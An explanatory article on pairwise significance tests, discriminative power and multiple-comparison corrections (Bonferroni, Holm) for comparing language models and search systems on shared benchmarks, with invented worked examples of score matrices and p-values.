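# Discriminative power of evaluation metrics: pairwise significance tests and corrections for multiple comparisons

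## What it means for one model to beat another on a benchmark

A benchmark is a set of items (questions, tasks or queries) that every model answers. A metric is a rule for scoring a model's output on each item, plus a method of averaging those scores. The metric's discriminative power is the share of all model pairs whose scores differ significantly under a stated statistical test. Tetsuya Sakai introduced discriminative power in 2006, in research on search engines, as a way to choose between competing metrics. Researchers now also apply it to AI agents, and they use the significance tests it relies on for language model leaderboards.

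One model may score higher than another on a benchmark because it is better or because the particular items happened to favour it. Published results often don't show which. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a "highest number is best" habit, in which developers print the top score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead is statistically significant.

### Five models, 500 items

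Suppose five models, A to E, answer the same 500 items, and each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The results form a score matrix with 500 rows, one per item, and five columns, one per model. The average of a column is the number that a leaderboard prints. (The figures here are invented, but a real matrix could produce them.)

| Model | Items right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 430 | 86.0% |
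| B | 418 | 83.6% |
| C | 410 | 82.0% |
| D | 385 | 77.0% |
| E | 380 | 76.0% |

A leads B by 12 of 500 items, or 2.4 points. The two models had the same result on 428 items, both right or both wrong, so those items don't affect the gap. The lead comes from the other 72, of which A alone got 42 right and B alone got 30. On a fresh set of 500 items of the same kind, the models would disagree on different items, with a different split. Even if A's true advantage were exactly 2.4 points, B would tie or beat A on roughly one fresh set in twelve.

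On a benchmark of a few thousand items, a two-point gap between models is often within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models. Its re-analysis of one public comparison found that, after correcting for multiple comparisons, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

### The items as a sample

The idea of a "fresh set" assumes a source of further items. Miller explicitly treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items, which nobody ever sees in full, and the benchmark score as an estimate of the score on that population. Search researchers had made a similar assumption earlier. *Statistical Precision of Information Retrieval Evaluation* treats a test collection as representative of a population of similar collections, and its model accurately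 predicted how much results would agree between random halves of one collection.

Some comparisons don't depend on the wider population of items. If a prize goes to whichever model gets the most of these 500 items right, A wins, and no significance test is needed. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the items that could have been in it. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because their margin of error has to allow for the choice of items. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST notes in *New Report*, its announcement of the work.

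Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. The recorded gap between two models is still a fact about their recorded answers, but a claim about how they would do on a second run of the same items needs statistics. This randomness can add more noise than the choice of items. In Miller's example, answers are scored right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. The choice of items then contributes a variance of 1/12 to each item's score, and the randomness of the answers contributes 1/6, twice as much.

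Miller calls the population of items "hypothetical", and a benchmark's builders may have picked its items by convenience. *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Smucker, Allan and Carterette, 2007) points out that one common test, the randomisation test, does not assume random sampling. The test estimates how often randomly swapping the two models' labels would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. A small p-value is therefore evidence only that the models differ on the items in the benchmark, and extending that conclusion to other items requires the sampling assumption.

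Even if the assumption holds, the result supports conclusions only about more items of the same kind. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* uses the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, the same score as A. Concluding that this model has strong reasoning ability requires much more justification than concluding that it would answer about 86% of similar questions correctly, and a larger benchmark does not provide that justification.

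### The vocabulary of testing

A significance test starts with a null hypothesis, here that the two models perform equally well. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. Papers on search evaluation also call it the achieved significance level (ASL).

If A and B were equally good, each of the 72 items on which they disagree would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. Seventy-two tosses split 42 to 30, or more unevenly, about one time in five, so the p-value is 0.20. This is the probability that either model would lead by at least 12 items if the two were equally good, not the probability that they are equally good.

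The significance level, alpha, is the threshold the analyst fixes in advance, usually 0.05. If the p-value is at or below alpha, the result counts as significant and the analyst rejects the null hypothesis. The p-value for the comparison of A and B is far above alpha, so the difference between them is not significant.

A Type I error is declaring a difference between two models that do not differ. Alpha caps the rate of these errors. With a threshold of 0.05, two equal models will come out as different on no more than about one item set in twenty. A Type II error is missing a real difference. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a true difference of a given size. If A's true advantage over B is 2.4 points, a test on 500 items will detect it less than a third of the time. A common target for power is 80%, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses to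 calculate how many items a comparison needs. The result for A and B is therefore a poor reason to call them equal, because the benchmark is too small to settle whether they differ.

The size of a gap between two models' scores means little without the number of test items. In Miller's fictional comparison, a lead of 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics problems is significant, while a lead of 3.1 points on 164 programming problems is not. A consistent and significant lead can also be too small for any user to notice, as Sakai warns in the lecture *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*. Sakai also advises authors to report the p-value itself, because "significant at 0.05" doesn't show whether it was 0.03 or 0.0001.

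### From one pair to every pair

A leaderboard lets readers compare every model with every other. K models form K(K−1)/2 pairs, because each model has K−1 rivals and multiplying K by K−1 counts every pair twice. Five models form 10 pairs, and ten models form 45. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so the 129 search systems that entered one evaluation in 1999 form 8,256 pairs.

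Here are all ten pairs from the example, each with the same coin-toss calculation.

| Pair | Gap (points) | Only the first right | Only the second right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 2.4 | 42 | 30 | 0.20 |
| A–C | 4.0 | 51 | 31 | 0.036 |
| A–D | 9.0 | 76 | 31 | below 0.001 |
| A–E | 10.0 | 81 | 31 | below 0.001 |
| B–C | 1.6 | 40 | 32 | 0.41 |
| B–D | 6.6 | 68 | 35 | 0.002 |
| B–E | 7.6 | 71 | 33 | below 0.001 |
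| C–D | 5.0 | 63 | 38 | 0.017 |
| C–E | 6.0 | 67 | 37 | 0.004 |
| D–E | 1.0 | 32 | 27 | 0.60 |

At an alpha of 0.05, the test finds a significant difference in seven of the ten pairs. Each of the ten tests could produce a Type I error, and the p-values are not corrected for this. The results don't give a complete ranking, because A differs significantly from C but B does not differ significantly from either.

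Discriminative power is the share of all pairs that are separated, here 7/10 or 70%. Scoring the same outputs with a different metric, such as one that gives partial credit, changes the matrix and the p-values, and may raise or lower that share. Sakai designed the measure to compare metrics in this way.

### Why search researchers wanted it

In information retrieval, a model is called a "system" or "run", and an item is called a "topic" or "query". *Evaluating evaluation metrics based on the bootstrap* (Sakai, 2006) proposed discriminative power when researchers had many ways to score a ranked list of documents and no agreed way to choose among them. An earlier measure of stability, the swap rate, counts how often the order of two models reverses from one set of items to another. Discriminative power is based on significance tests instead, which *Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based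 on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests* (Sakai, 2007) argued makes it less ad hoc.

Items were also scarce. A typical test collection had only about 50, because each one needs people to read documents and judge their relevance. *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics* puts the number needed at about 5,000 judged queries when the differences between search engines are very small. A metric that gives steadier differences from item to item is therefore useful. If one metric gives a p-value of 0.0001 for a pair of models and another gives 0.3 for the same pair on the same items, and this happens for pair after pair, researchers using the first metric will need fewer items to reach a conclusion. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on Metric Stability*, give this saving of effort as the reason to want discriminative power.

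Research on AI agents has adopted discriminative power as a measure. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) reports that one metric separated 74.9% of system pairs, averaged over five benchmarks, and another separated 49.7%.

### What the figure depends on besides the metric

The 70% figure depends on the metric, but also on the models, the items, the significance test and its threshold.

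The choice of models may matter most. Removing D and E from the example leaves three pairs, of which only A–C is separated, so discriminative power falls from 70% to 33% with the same metric. Webber and colleagues note that weak systems inflate the figure, because almost every strong system beats almost every very weak one. Some researchers drop the worst quarter of entrants to exclude defective ones, which also changes the figure. Near-duplicates lower it. *On Penalising Late Arrival of Relevant Documents in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Sakai, 2007) kept only the best entry from each of 15 teams, since two entries from one team could be almost identical.

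More items generally mean more separated pairs, but the kind of item also matters. On one of the five agent benchmarks, both metrics separated 74.6% of pairs, while on another, one metric separated 84.1% and the other 27.6%. The benchmarks may differ in several ways, so the contrast cannot be attributed to the items alone, but it does show that an average over benchmarks can be a poor estimate for any one of them.

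The choice of test can change whether the difference between two systems is significant. Smucker and colleagues compared two real search systems on 50 items and got p-values from 0.01 to 0.36, depending on the test. Correcting for multiple comparisons across the whole set of pairs also lowers the number of significant differences. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six language models of similar accuracy on 1,497 shared items. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly before the correction and three after it, lowering discriminative power from 33% to 20%. Sakai's original method tested each pair separately, but on the page for his software, *BOOTS* (Sakai, 2016), he now describes a test of all pairs at once as "more appropriate".

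Lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces the number of separated pairs in the example from seven to five. It can also change which metric looks best. In Sakai's data from 15 search systems and 50 items, generalised average precision separated 80 of the 105 system pairs at 0.05, and Q-measure separated 79. At 0.01, generalised average precision separated 64 and Q-measure 68.

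## Testing one pair of models

Measuring discriminative power requires counting the pairs of models that differ significantly, so the first step is to test a single pair. When two models answer the same items, every common test starts from the paired differences, which are one model's score minus the other's on each item. The tests differ in their null hypotheses and in how they compute a p-value from those differences.

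The example in this section is a new invented pair, again called A and B, with 500 items scored right or wrong.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 288 | 62 | 350 |
| A wrong | 38 | 112 | 150 |
| Total | 326 | 174 | 500 |

A scores 70.0% and B scores 65.2%, a gap of 4.8 points. The p-value for this gap depends on the test.

| Test | Null hypothesis | p-value |
|---|---|---|
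| McNemar, normal approximation | When only one model is right, it is equally likely to be A or B | 0.016 |
| McNemar, exact | The same | 0.021 |
| Paired t-test | The mean difference is zero | 0.016 |
| Permutation test | The two models' scores on an item are interchangeable | 0.021 |
| Paired bootstrap | The mean difference is zero | 0.018 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | The differences are symmetric around zero | 0.016 |
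| Unpaired z-test | Two models tested on separate items have equal means | 0.10 |

The difference between A and B is significant at the 0.05 level under every paired test, but not under the unpaired test, which ignores that both models answered the same items.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, is for right-or-wrong scores. It uses only the items that exactly one model got right, which statisticians call discordant. Let b be the number that A alone got right and c the number that B alone got right. By the same coin-toss reasoning as before, the lead b − c would have a mean of 0 and a variance of b + c if the models were equally good. Dividing the lead by its standard deviation gives

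z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (62 − 38) / √100 = 2.4

A standard normal variable falls at least 2.4 from zero with probability 0.016. Some software reports z² instead and compares it with a chi-squared distribution, which gives the same p-value.

The ten-pair table earlier uses the exact version. The probability of 62 or more heads in 100 tosses is 0.0105, and doubling it to allow for a lead by either model gives 0.021. The approximation gives a slightly low p-value because the number of heads is always a whole number, while the normal curve is continuous. The "continuity correction" subtracts 1 from the lead before dividing, which gives z = 2.3 and raises the p-value to 0.021 too. The *evalci* library uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant items and the corrected approximation otherwise.

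The 400 items on which A and B agree don't appear in the formula. A split of 62 to 38 on a benchmark of 5,000 items would give the same p-value, although the gap would be only half a point.

### The paired t-test and the effect of pairing

The paired t-test works for any kind of score, including partial credit. Its null hypothesis is that the mean difference over the whole population of items is zero. If D̄ is the mean of the n differences and s is their standard deviation, then

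t = D̄ / (s / √n)

The denominator is the standard error, which estimates how much the mean difference would vary from one set of items to another. The p-value comes from the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is almost the same as the normal distribution when n is in the hundreds.

In the example, the difference is +1 on 62 items, −1 on 38 and 0 on 400. The mean is 0.048, the standard deviation 0.445 and the standard error 0.0199, so t = 2.41 and p = 0.016. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead is 0.9 to 8.7 percentage points.

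The t-test's result is so close to McNemar's because, for right-or-wrong scores, both tests divide the same lead by an estimate of its standard deviation. The t-test's estimate is only slightly smaller, because it subtracts the square of the observed mean difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the algebra.

In practice, the t-test requires only that the mean of the differences be roughly normal. With enough items, the central limit theorem makes it so, even for right-or-wrong scores, which are far from normally distributed. Many textbooks list normality as a condition of the test, but of the 25 statistics textbooks that *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026) reviewed, only two placed the assumption on the mean. *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that methods based on the theorem suit benchmarks with thousands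 of items but give poor estimates of uncertainty below a few hundred. An exact McNemar test is safer for these smaller benchmarks.

The unpaired test uses the standard error of each model's own score, which is 2.05 points for A and 2.13 for B. It combines them as √(2.05² + 2.13²) = 2.96 points, so z = 4.8 / 2.96 = 1.62 and p = 0.10. The paired standard error is only 1.99 points. The difference between them is the covariance of the two models' scores:

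Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

0.198 = 0.210 + 0.227 − 2 × 0.120

If A's successes were independent of B's, both models would be right on about 228 items (70.0% of 65.2% of 500). They are both right on 288, because mostly the same items are easy for both. The covariance is the difference of 60 items divided by 500, or 0.120. Subtracting it twice removes 55% of the variance given by the unpaired formula. That formula includes the variation in difficulty between items, which affects both models alike and is of little use in judging which is better.

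Search researchers had used paired tests for decades before Miller brought paired and clustered standard errors to language model evaluation in 2024. Miller calls the reduction in variance from pairing "free" because it needs only the item-by-item scores and no new data.

Wang later measured the usual size of the reduction by computing the paired variance for all pairs of models on many benchmarks. For models of similar accuracy, the paired variance was typically about half the unpaired variance and close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of the models. The standard error of a difference is then roughly the standard error of a single model's score, as in the example (1.99 points against 2.05). A reader who has only a table of accuracies can therefore make a rough paired test. The rule fails for models near chance on multiple-choice questions, because they guess more or less independently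 and pairing reduces the variance only slightly.

### Overlapping confidence intervals

Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap, although people often treat overlap as a sign that the models are indistinguishable. The 95% confidence interval for A runs from 66.0% to 74.0%, and the one for B from 61.0% to 69.4%. These intervals overlap by more than three points, yet the difference between the scores is significant.

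Two 95% intervals overlap unless the gap between the scores is larger than 1.96 times the sum of the two standard errors, which is 8.2 points here. In an unpaired test, a gap of 5.8 points is enough for significance, because the errors in two independent scores are unlikely to be large and in opposite directions at the same time. In the paired test, 3.9 points is enough. A difference can therefore be significant at the 0.05 level even when the intervals overlap, and it is significant whenever they don't.

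Shorter bars cause the opposite mistake, suggesting a difference that the data may not support. Many charts show one standard error on each side of the score. In the example, those bars run from 68.0% to 72.0% for A and from 63.1% to 67.3% for B, so they don't touch, yet the p-value would be 0.10 if the two models had answered separate sets of items. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out that such bars shrink the apparent uncertainty by about half. Bars with 95% intervals correct this, but the interval around the difference itself is more useful for comparing the models. It runs from 0.9 to 8.7 points, which excludes zero.

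### Permutation and bootstrap tests

The permutation test is the randomisation test mentioned earlier. Its null hypothesis is that the two models are interchangeable. Swapping their labels on an item flips the sign of the difference, so the procedure has three steps:

1. Flip the sign of each difference with probability one half, and record the new mean.
2. Repeat this many times.
3. Take as the p-value the share of these means that are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

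With n items there are 2ⁿ ways to assign the signs, so software usually samples them at random. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019) calculated in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* that estimating a one-sided p-value of 0.05 with an error of about 0.0005 takes 190,000 repetitions. Right-or-wrong scores don't require sampling. Flipping the sign of a zero difference changes nothing, so only the 100 discordant items matter, and the permutation test becomes the exact McNemar test.

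The bootstrap simulates drawing a new set of items by sampling 500 items with replacement from the original 500, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Both models' scores for an item stay together, which keeps the test paired. The mean differences from many such samples cluster around the observed gap of 4.8 points. The analyst shifts this distribution to centre on zero, as the null hypothesis assumes, and the p-value is the share of shifted means at least 4.8 points from zero.

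Sakai's original method for discriminative power used bootstrap tests with 1,000 draws per pair. Both resampling tests also work for statistics the t-test has no formula for, such as the median. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many items.

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

Frank Wilcoxon published this test in 1945 as a quick method for hand calculation. It replaces the differences with their ranks:

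1. Discard the items on which the difference is zero, leaving m items.
2. Rank the rest by the size of the difference, ignoring its sign, with 1 for the smallest.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences to get W.

Under the null hypothesis, each rank is equally likely to belong to a positive or a negative difference. W then has a mean of m(m + 1)/4 and, if there are no ties, a variance of m(m + 1)(2m + 1)/24. These give a z-score and p-value. The sign test is cruder still because it ignores the size of the differences. It applies the coin-toss calculation to the number of items each model wins.

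The Wilcoxon null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero, which is a stronger condition than equal means. Suppose a metric gives partial credit, and A scores 0.05 below B on 400 items and 0.20 above B on the other 100. A's losses and gains both total 20, so the models have the same average and the t-test gives p = 1. The Wilcoxon test gives z = −5.8, a highly significant result in favour of B. With the same proportions on only 50 items, the p-value would be about 0.06, so adding items makes the Wilcoxon result more significant even though the averages remain equal.

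B does better on a typical item, so the result is not simply an error. But a leaderboard ranks models by their averages, and a significant Wilcoxon result is not evidence that the averages differ.

The choice of test matters for graded scores, such as partial credit and most search metrics, but not for right-or-wrong scores. With right-or-wrong scores, every non-zero difference has the same size, so all the ranks tie and the signed-rank test gives z = 2.4 in the main example, the same as McNemar's test. Differences that can only be +1, 0 or −1 are also automatically symmetric if their mean is zero.

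### Why studies of the tests disagree

Search researchers have studied the choice of test with real and simulated data, and have come to opposite recommendations.

Smucker and colleagues used real results from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which runs shared evaluations of search systems. They ran every test on 18,820 pairs of systems, each scored on 50 items. After they removed the pairs that were very different according to every test, the p-values from the t-test, permutation test and bootstrap were typically within about 0.01 of each other. The Wilcoxon p-values differed from these by about 0.15, and the sign test's by about 0.26. In the pair mentioned earlier, whose p-value depended heavily on the test, the better system had a clearly higher mean score but won on only 29 of 50 items. The difference was significant under the t-test, just short of significant under the Wilcoxon test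 and far from significant under the sign test. Smucker and colleagues recommended dropping the Wilcoxon and sign tests, mainly because researchers report differences in means and these tests measure something else.

The comparison shows that the tests disagree, but not which one is right, because nobody knows which of the real systems truly differ. In *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Parapar, Losada and colleagues objected that Smucker's team had used the permutation test as the reference, although it also makes errors. They instead simulated search results, so that they knew which systems differed. For each real system and query, they fitted one distribution to the scores of relevant documents and another to those of irrelevant ones, then sampled from both to create artificial rankings. Two rankings from the same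 model represented equally good systems. To create a better system, they raised the average score of the relevant documents by up to 30%.

When the two systems were equal, the Wilcoxon and permutation tests had Type I error rates close to the intended 5%, and the other tests had lower rates. When the systems differed, the Wilcoxon and sign tests had the most power. Parapar and colleagues therefore recommended the Wilcoxon and sign tests, which Smucker's team wanted to abandon.

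Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic also used simulation, but simulated new items for the same systems. They modelled the joint distribution of two systems' scores, drew sets of 25, 50 or 100 items from it, and computed over 500 million p-values across five metrics. With 50 items and a threshold of 0.05, the t-test and permutation test had a Type I error rate of 5%, and the bootstrap 5.9%. The Wilcoxon and sign tests made too many Type I errors, and their error rates rose with the number of items. The sign test had the least power, and the other tests had similar power. They recommended the t-test for differences in means and the permutation test for other statistics.

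The Type I results conflict largely because the teams defined equal systems differently. In Parapar's simulation, both rankings come from the same model answering the same query, so either is equally likely to score higher by any given amount. The differences are therefore symmetric, and the Wilcoxon test's assumption holds exactly. Urbano suggests that this symmetry explains the conflict. In the 2019 simulation, the two systems had the same distribution of scores, which guarantees equal means but not symmetric differences.

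The results on power may conflict for a similar reason. Parapar gave the improved systems an advantage on every query, and tests that count or rank wins are good at detecting many small gains. Urbano's team instead set the difference between the systems' average scores.

The disagreement then depends on whether real differences are symmetric. Urbano measured the skewness of the differences within 53,703 pairs of TREC systems, where 0 means symmetric and larger absolute values mean more lopsided. Half the pairs had an absolute skewness above roughly 0.5, and a quarter above roughly 1. He then simulated data with these levels of skewness and a true mean difference of zero, so every significant result was a Type I error. The target error rate was 5%.

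| Items | t-test, skewness 0.5 | Wilcoxon, skewness 0.5 | t-test, skewness 1 | Wilcoxon, skewness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.2% | 6.1% | 5.4% | 9.2% |
| 500 | 5.1% | 15.6% | 5.1% | 45.2% |
| 5,000 | 5.0% | 84.1% | 5.0% | 100% |

The problem is modest with the 50 items of a typical search collection, which may be why the argument lasted so long, but it is severe on a benchmark with thousands of graded items. The t-test performs poorly only when the data are very skewed and there are few items. At a skewness of 5, its error rate is 9.8% with 50 items and 5.8% with 500.

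The evidence favours the t-test and the permutation test for claims about average scores on new items. Urbano does not present the t-test as right for every case, and notes that nobody has yet run the same check for skewness on the permutation and bootstrap tests. The bootstrap makes slightly too many errors, but the excess shrinks as the number of items grows, so it matters less on large benchmarks.

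Even with a sound test, a significant result can favor the worse system. In the 2019 simulations of one metric, with 50 items and a true difference of 0.01, the t-test was significant in 9.5% of comparisons. In about one in fourteen of those significant results, the worse system appeared better.

### Items that come in clusters

All the tests so far assume the items are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage or translations of one problem into several languages. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. If a model misreads a passage, it may get all the questions on it wrong, so those questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

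Miller's solution is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed. For a paired comparison, the analyst subtracts the overall mean from each difference and adds up the results within each cluster. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the cluster totals,

SE = √(S₁² + S₂² + …) / n

When the differences within a cluster are unrelated, they tend to cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. But if they all go in the same direction, the cluster totals are large, and each cluster counts as little more than one item.

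The correction can be large. For single-model scores, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP and 1.88 times on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, it was only 1.10 times. The effect on a paired difference may be smaller, because some of what questions on the same passage share affects both models equally and cancels out.

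Suppose the 500 items in the main example were five questions on each of 100 passages, and the paired differences for questions on the same passage had a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the mean difference would be 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large, and the standard error would rise from 1.99 points to 2.67. The t-value would fall from 2.41 to 1.80 and the p-value would rise to 0.07, so the difference would no longer be significant.

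The usual form of McNemar's test does not account for clusters. The resampling tests are easy to adapt. A permutation test can flip the signs of a whole cluster together, and a bootstrap can draw whole clusters, as *evalci* does for its confidence intervals. Wang's rule of thumb does not correct for clusters, so it will be too optimistic on benchmarks like DROP.

### Several answers to the same item

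Language models answer partly at random, so evaluators often collect several answers to each item, but these repeats are not extra items. Suppose A and B each answered the 500 items ten times and neither happened to change any of its answers. Treating the results as 5,000 items would turn the split of 62 to 38 into 620 to 380 and raise z from 2.4 to 7.6, although the repeats had added no information about which model is better.

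The correct procedure is to average each model's scores on each item, take the difference between the two averages, and test the 500 differences. The paired t-test and permutation test both work on these averages. McNemar's test doesn't, because the scores are no longer just right or wrong. Anthropic notes in its summary of Miller's paper that the evaluation framework Inspect computes standard errors this way through its "epochs" setting.

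Averaging is still worth doing, because it reduces the part of the noise that comes from the models' randomness. With K answers per item, the variance of the mean difference is

(ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²) / K) / n

Here ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the models' expected scores, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of each model's repeated answers. Sampling more answers per item shrinks the σ terms but doesn't change ω². In Miller's earlier example, a single model's chances of success on the items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two answers per item then cut the variance of its score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

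Averaging many answers per problem can help more in paired comparisons, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between problems. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the standard error of a typical paired comparison falls from 4 points with one answer per problem to 1 to 2 points with many. The smallest significant gap falls from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

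Another way to remove the randomness is to lower the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Miller advises against it. In the same evenly spread example, applied to true-or-false questions, a model at temperature zero always gets an item right if its chance of doing so was above one half, and always gets it wrong if the chance was below. The variance between items rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which is the total variance of a single random answer. The noise has therefore become variance between items, which averaging repeated answers to the same item can't reduce.

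Averaging also means that the test compares how often a single answer from each model is right. Wang gives the example of two models that have a 60% and a 90% chance of answering each question correctly. A test on averaged answers will easily distinguish them. If the evaluator instead takes each model's most common answer over many attempts, both can score 100%, and the test will then find no difference.

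## Correcting for many comparisons at once

Each pairwise test risks a Type I error, so testing every pair makes it more likely that some pairs counted as significant don't differ. A correction for multiple comparisons reduces this risk by requiring a smaller p-value for each pair.

Suppose the ten pairs formed by five models have these p-values: 0.0001, 0.0008, 0.0041, 0.0060, 0.0085, 0.0164, 0.027, 0.048, 0.21 and 0.62. The numbers are invented, but the sixth is the p-value of the 62-to-38 split in the previous section. The metric separates between three and eight of the ten pairs, depending on the correction.

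| Correction | What it keeps to 5% | What it assumes about the tests | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Risk of a Type I error in each pair | Nothing | 8 |
| Bonferroni | Family-wise error rate | Nothing | 3 |
| Holm | Family-wise error rate | Nothing | 4 |
| Tukey's HSD | Family-wise error rate | All differences have the same variance | 4 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | False discovery rate | Independence, or a form of positive dependence | 7 |
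| Benjamini-Yekutieli | False discovery rate | Nothing | 5 |

### The family-wise error rate

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one Type I error in a whole set of comparisons. Suppose all the models are equally good and the m tests are independent. Each test avoids a Type I error with probability 1 − α, and all m avoid one with probability (1 − α)ᵐ, so

family-wise error rate = 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

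If no pair truly differs and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at an alpha of 0.05 is 40% for 10 pairs, 54% for 15 and 90% for 45. With 20 models, there are 190 pairs and the chance is above 99.99%.

The formula overstates the risk for pairs of models because the tests are not independent. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equal models answering 400 shared items and repeated the experiment 2,000 times. At least one of the six pairs differed significantly in 19.2% of the repetitions, while the formula gives 26.5%.

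The rate is lower because the pairs overlap. If A happens to do well on a set of items, its leads over B, C and D all grow, so false positives tend to occur together. Six tests at 0.05 produce an average of 0.3 false positives per set of items whether or not the tests are independent, so when false positives occur together, fewer sets contain any. In the simulation, sets with at least one false positive have about 1.6 on average, compared with 1.1 under independence.

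Mandujano Reyes also mentions that the simulated models tended to succeed on the same items, with a correlation of 0.5, but the effect doesn't depend on this correlation. Whatever makes an item easy for every model cancels out of the differences, and the A–B and A–C differences still share the chance variation in A's scores. For equal models with equally variable scores, the theoretical family-wise error rate is about 20% with four models and 29% with five. The rate for five models is well below the 40% from the formula, but still almost six times the intended 5%.

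### Bonferroni

The Bonferroni correction divides alpha by the number of tests. With ten pairs and an alpha of 0.05, a p-value must be at or below 0.05/10 = 0.005 to be significant. Three of the ten p-values in the example meet this threshold.

The correction relies on the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. If m₀ of the m pairs really are equal, each has a probability of at most α/m of coming out as significant, so

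P(at least one Type I error) ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α

The union bound holds however the events are related, so the correction doesn't require the tests to be independent. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, a guide for machine learning researchers, repeats the mistaken claim that the correction is weak because it assumes independence. Assuming independence would hardly help, since setting the earlier formula equal to 0.05 and solving for the threshold gives 0.00512 for ten tests instead of 0.005.

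The Bonferroni correction loses some power when false positives tend to occur together, because it relies on the sum of the tests' error probabilities, which counts a set of items with three false positives three times. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, the family-wise error rate after Bonferroni was 4.2%, a little under the permitted 5%.

Software often multiplies the p-values by m instead of dividing alpha by it, and caps the result at 1. These adjusted p-values can be compared directly with 0.05. The third pair's adjusted p-value is 0.041 and the fourth's is 0.060. Confidence intervals also need correcting. For ten pairs, a Bonferroni interval extends 2.81 standard errors on each side of the gap instead of 1.96. The interval for the 62-to-38 pair then runs from −0.8 to 10.4 points, which includes zero.

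### Holm

Bonferroni's threshold allows for the possibility that all m pairs are equal. Once the data have shown that some pairs differ, fewer are left that could produce a Type I error. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, used this to raise the threshold step by step:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is larger than that, stop, and no pair is significant.
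3. Otherwise, declare that pair significant and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), the one after with α/(m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That pair and all the later ones are not significant.

In the example, the fourth p-value, 0.0060, is below 0.05/7 = 0.0071, so Holm's method finds a significant difference that Bonferroni misses. The fifth, 0.0085, is just above 0.05/6 = 0.0083, so the procedure stops.

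Holm's proof that the family-wise error rate stays at or below α also uses only the union bound. If m₀ pairs are truly equal, then with probability at least 1 − α, all their p-values are above α/m₀. When the procedure reaches the first of these equal pairs, at least m₀ pairs remain, including this one, because all the pairs before it differ. The threshold is α divided by the number remaining, so it is at most α/m₀. The equal pair's p-value is therefore above the threshold, and the procedure stops without a Type I error.

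Every threshold in Holm's method is at least as high as Bonferroni's, so Holm's method separates every pair that Bonferroni does and sometimes more. The gain is largest when some differences are obvious. In Holm's example of ten independent tests, four have no effect, four have very large effects and two have moderate ones. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 43.9% of the time and Holm's method 56.5%, because the four large effects pass first and raise the threshold for the next test from α/10 to α/6.

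Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call Holm's method "uniformly better" than Bonferroni. They suggest that researchers neglected it because Holm described it in terms of rejecting hypotheses instead of p-values. Its adjusted p-values are easy to compute. The method multiplies the smallest p-value by m, the next by m − 1 and so on, then raises any result lower than the one before it to match. The fourth pair's adjusted p-value is 0.042 and the fifth's is 0.051. Bonferroni's one advantage is that its confidence intervals are simple, and Holm's method cannot produce narrower ones.

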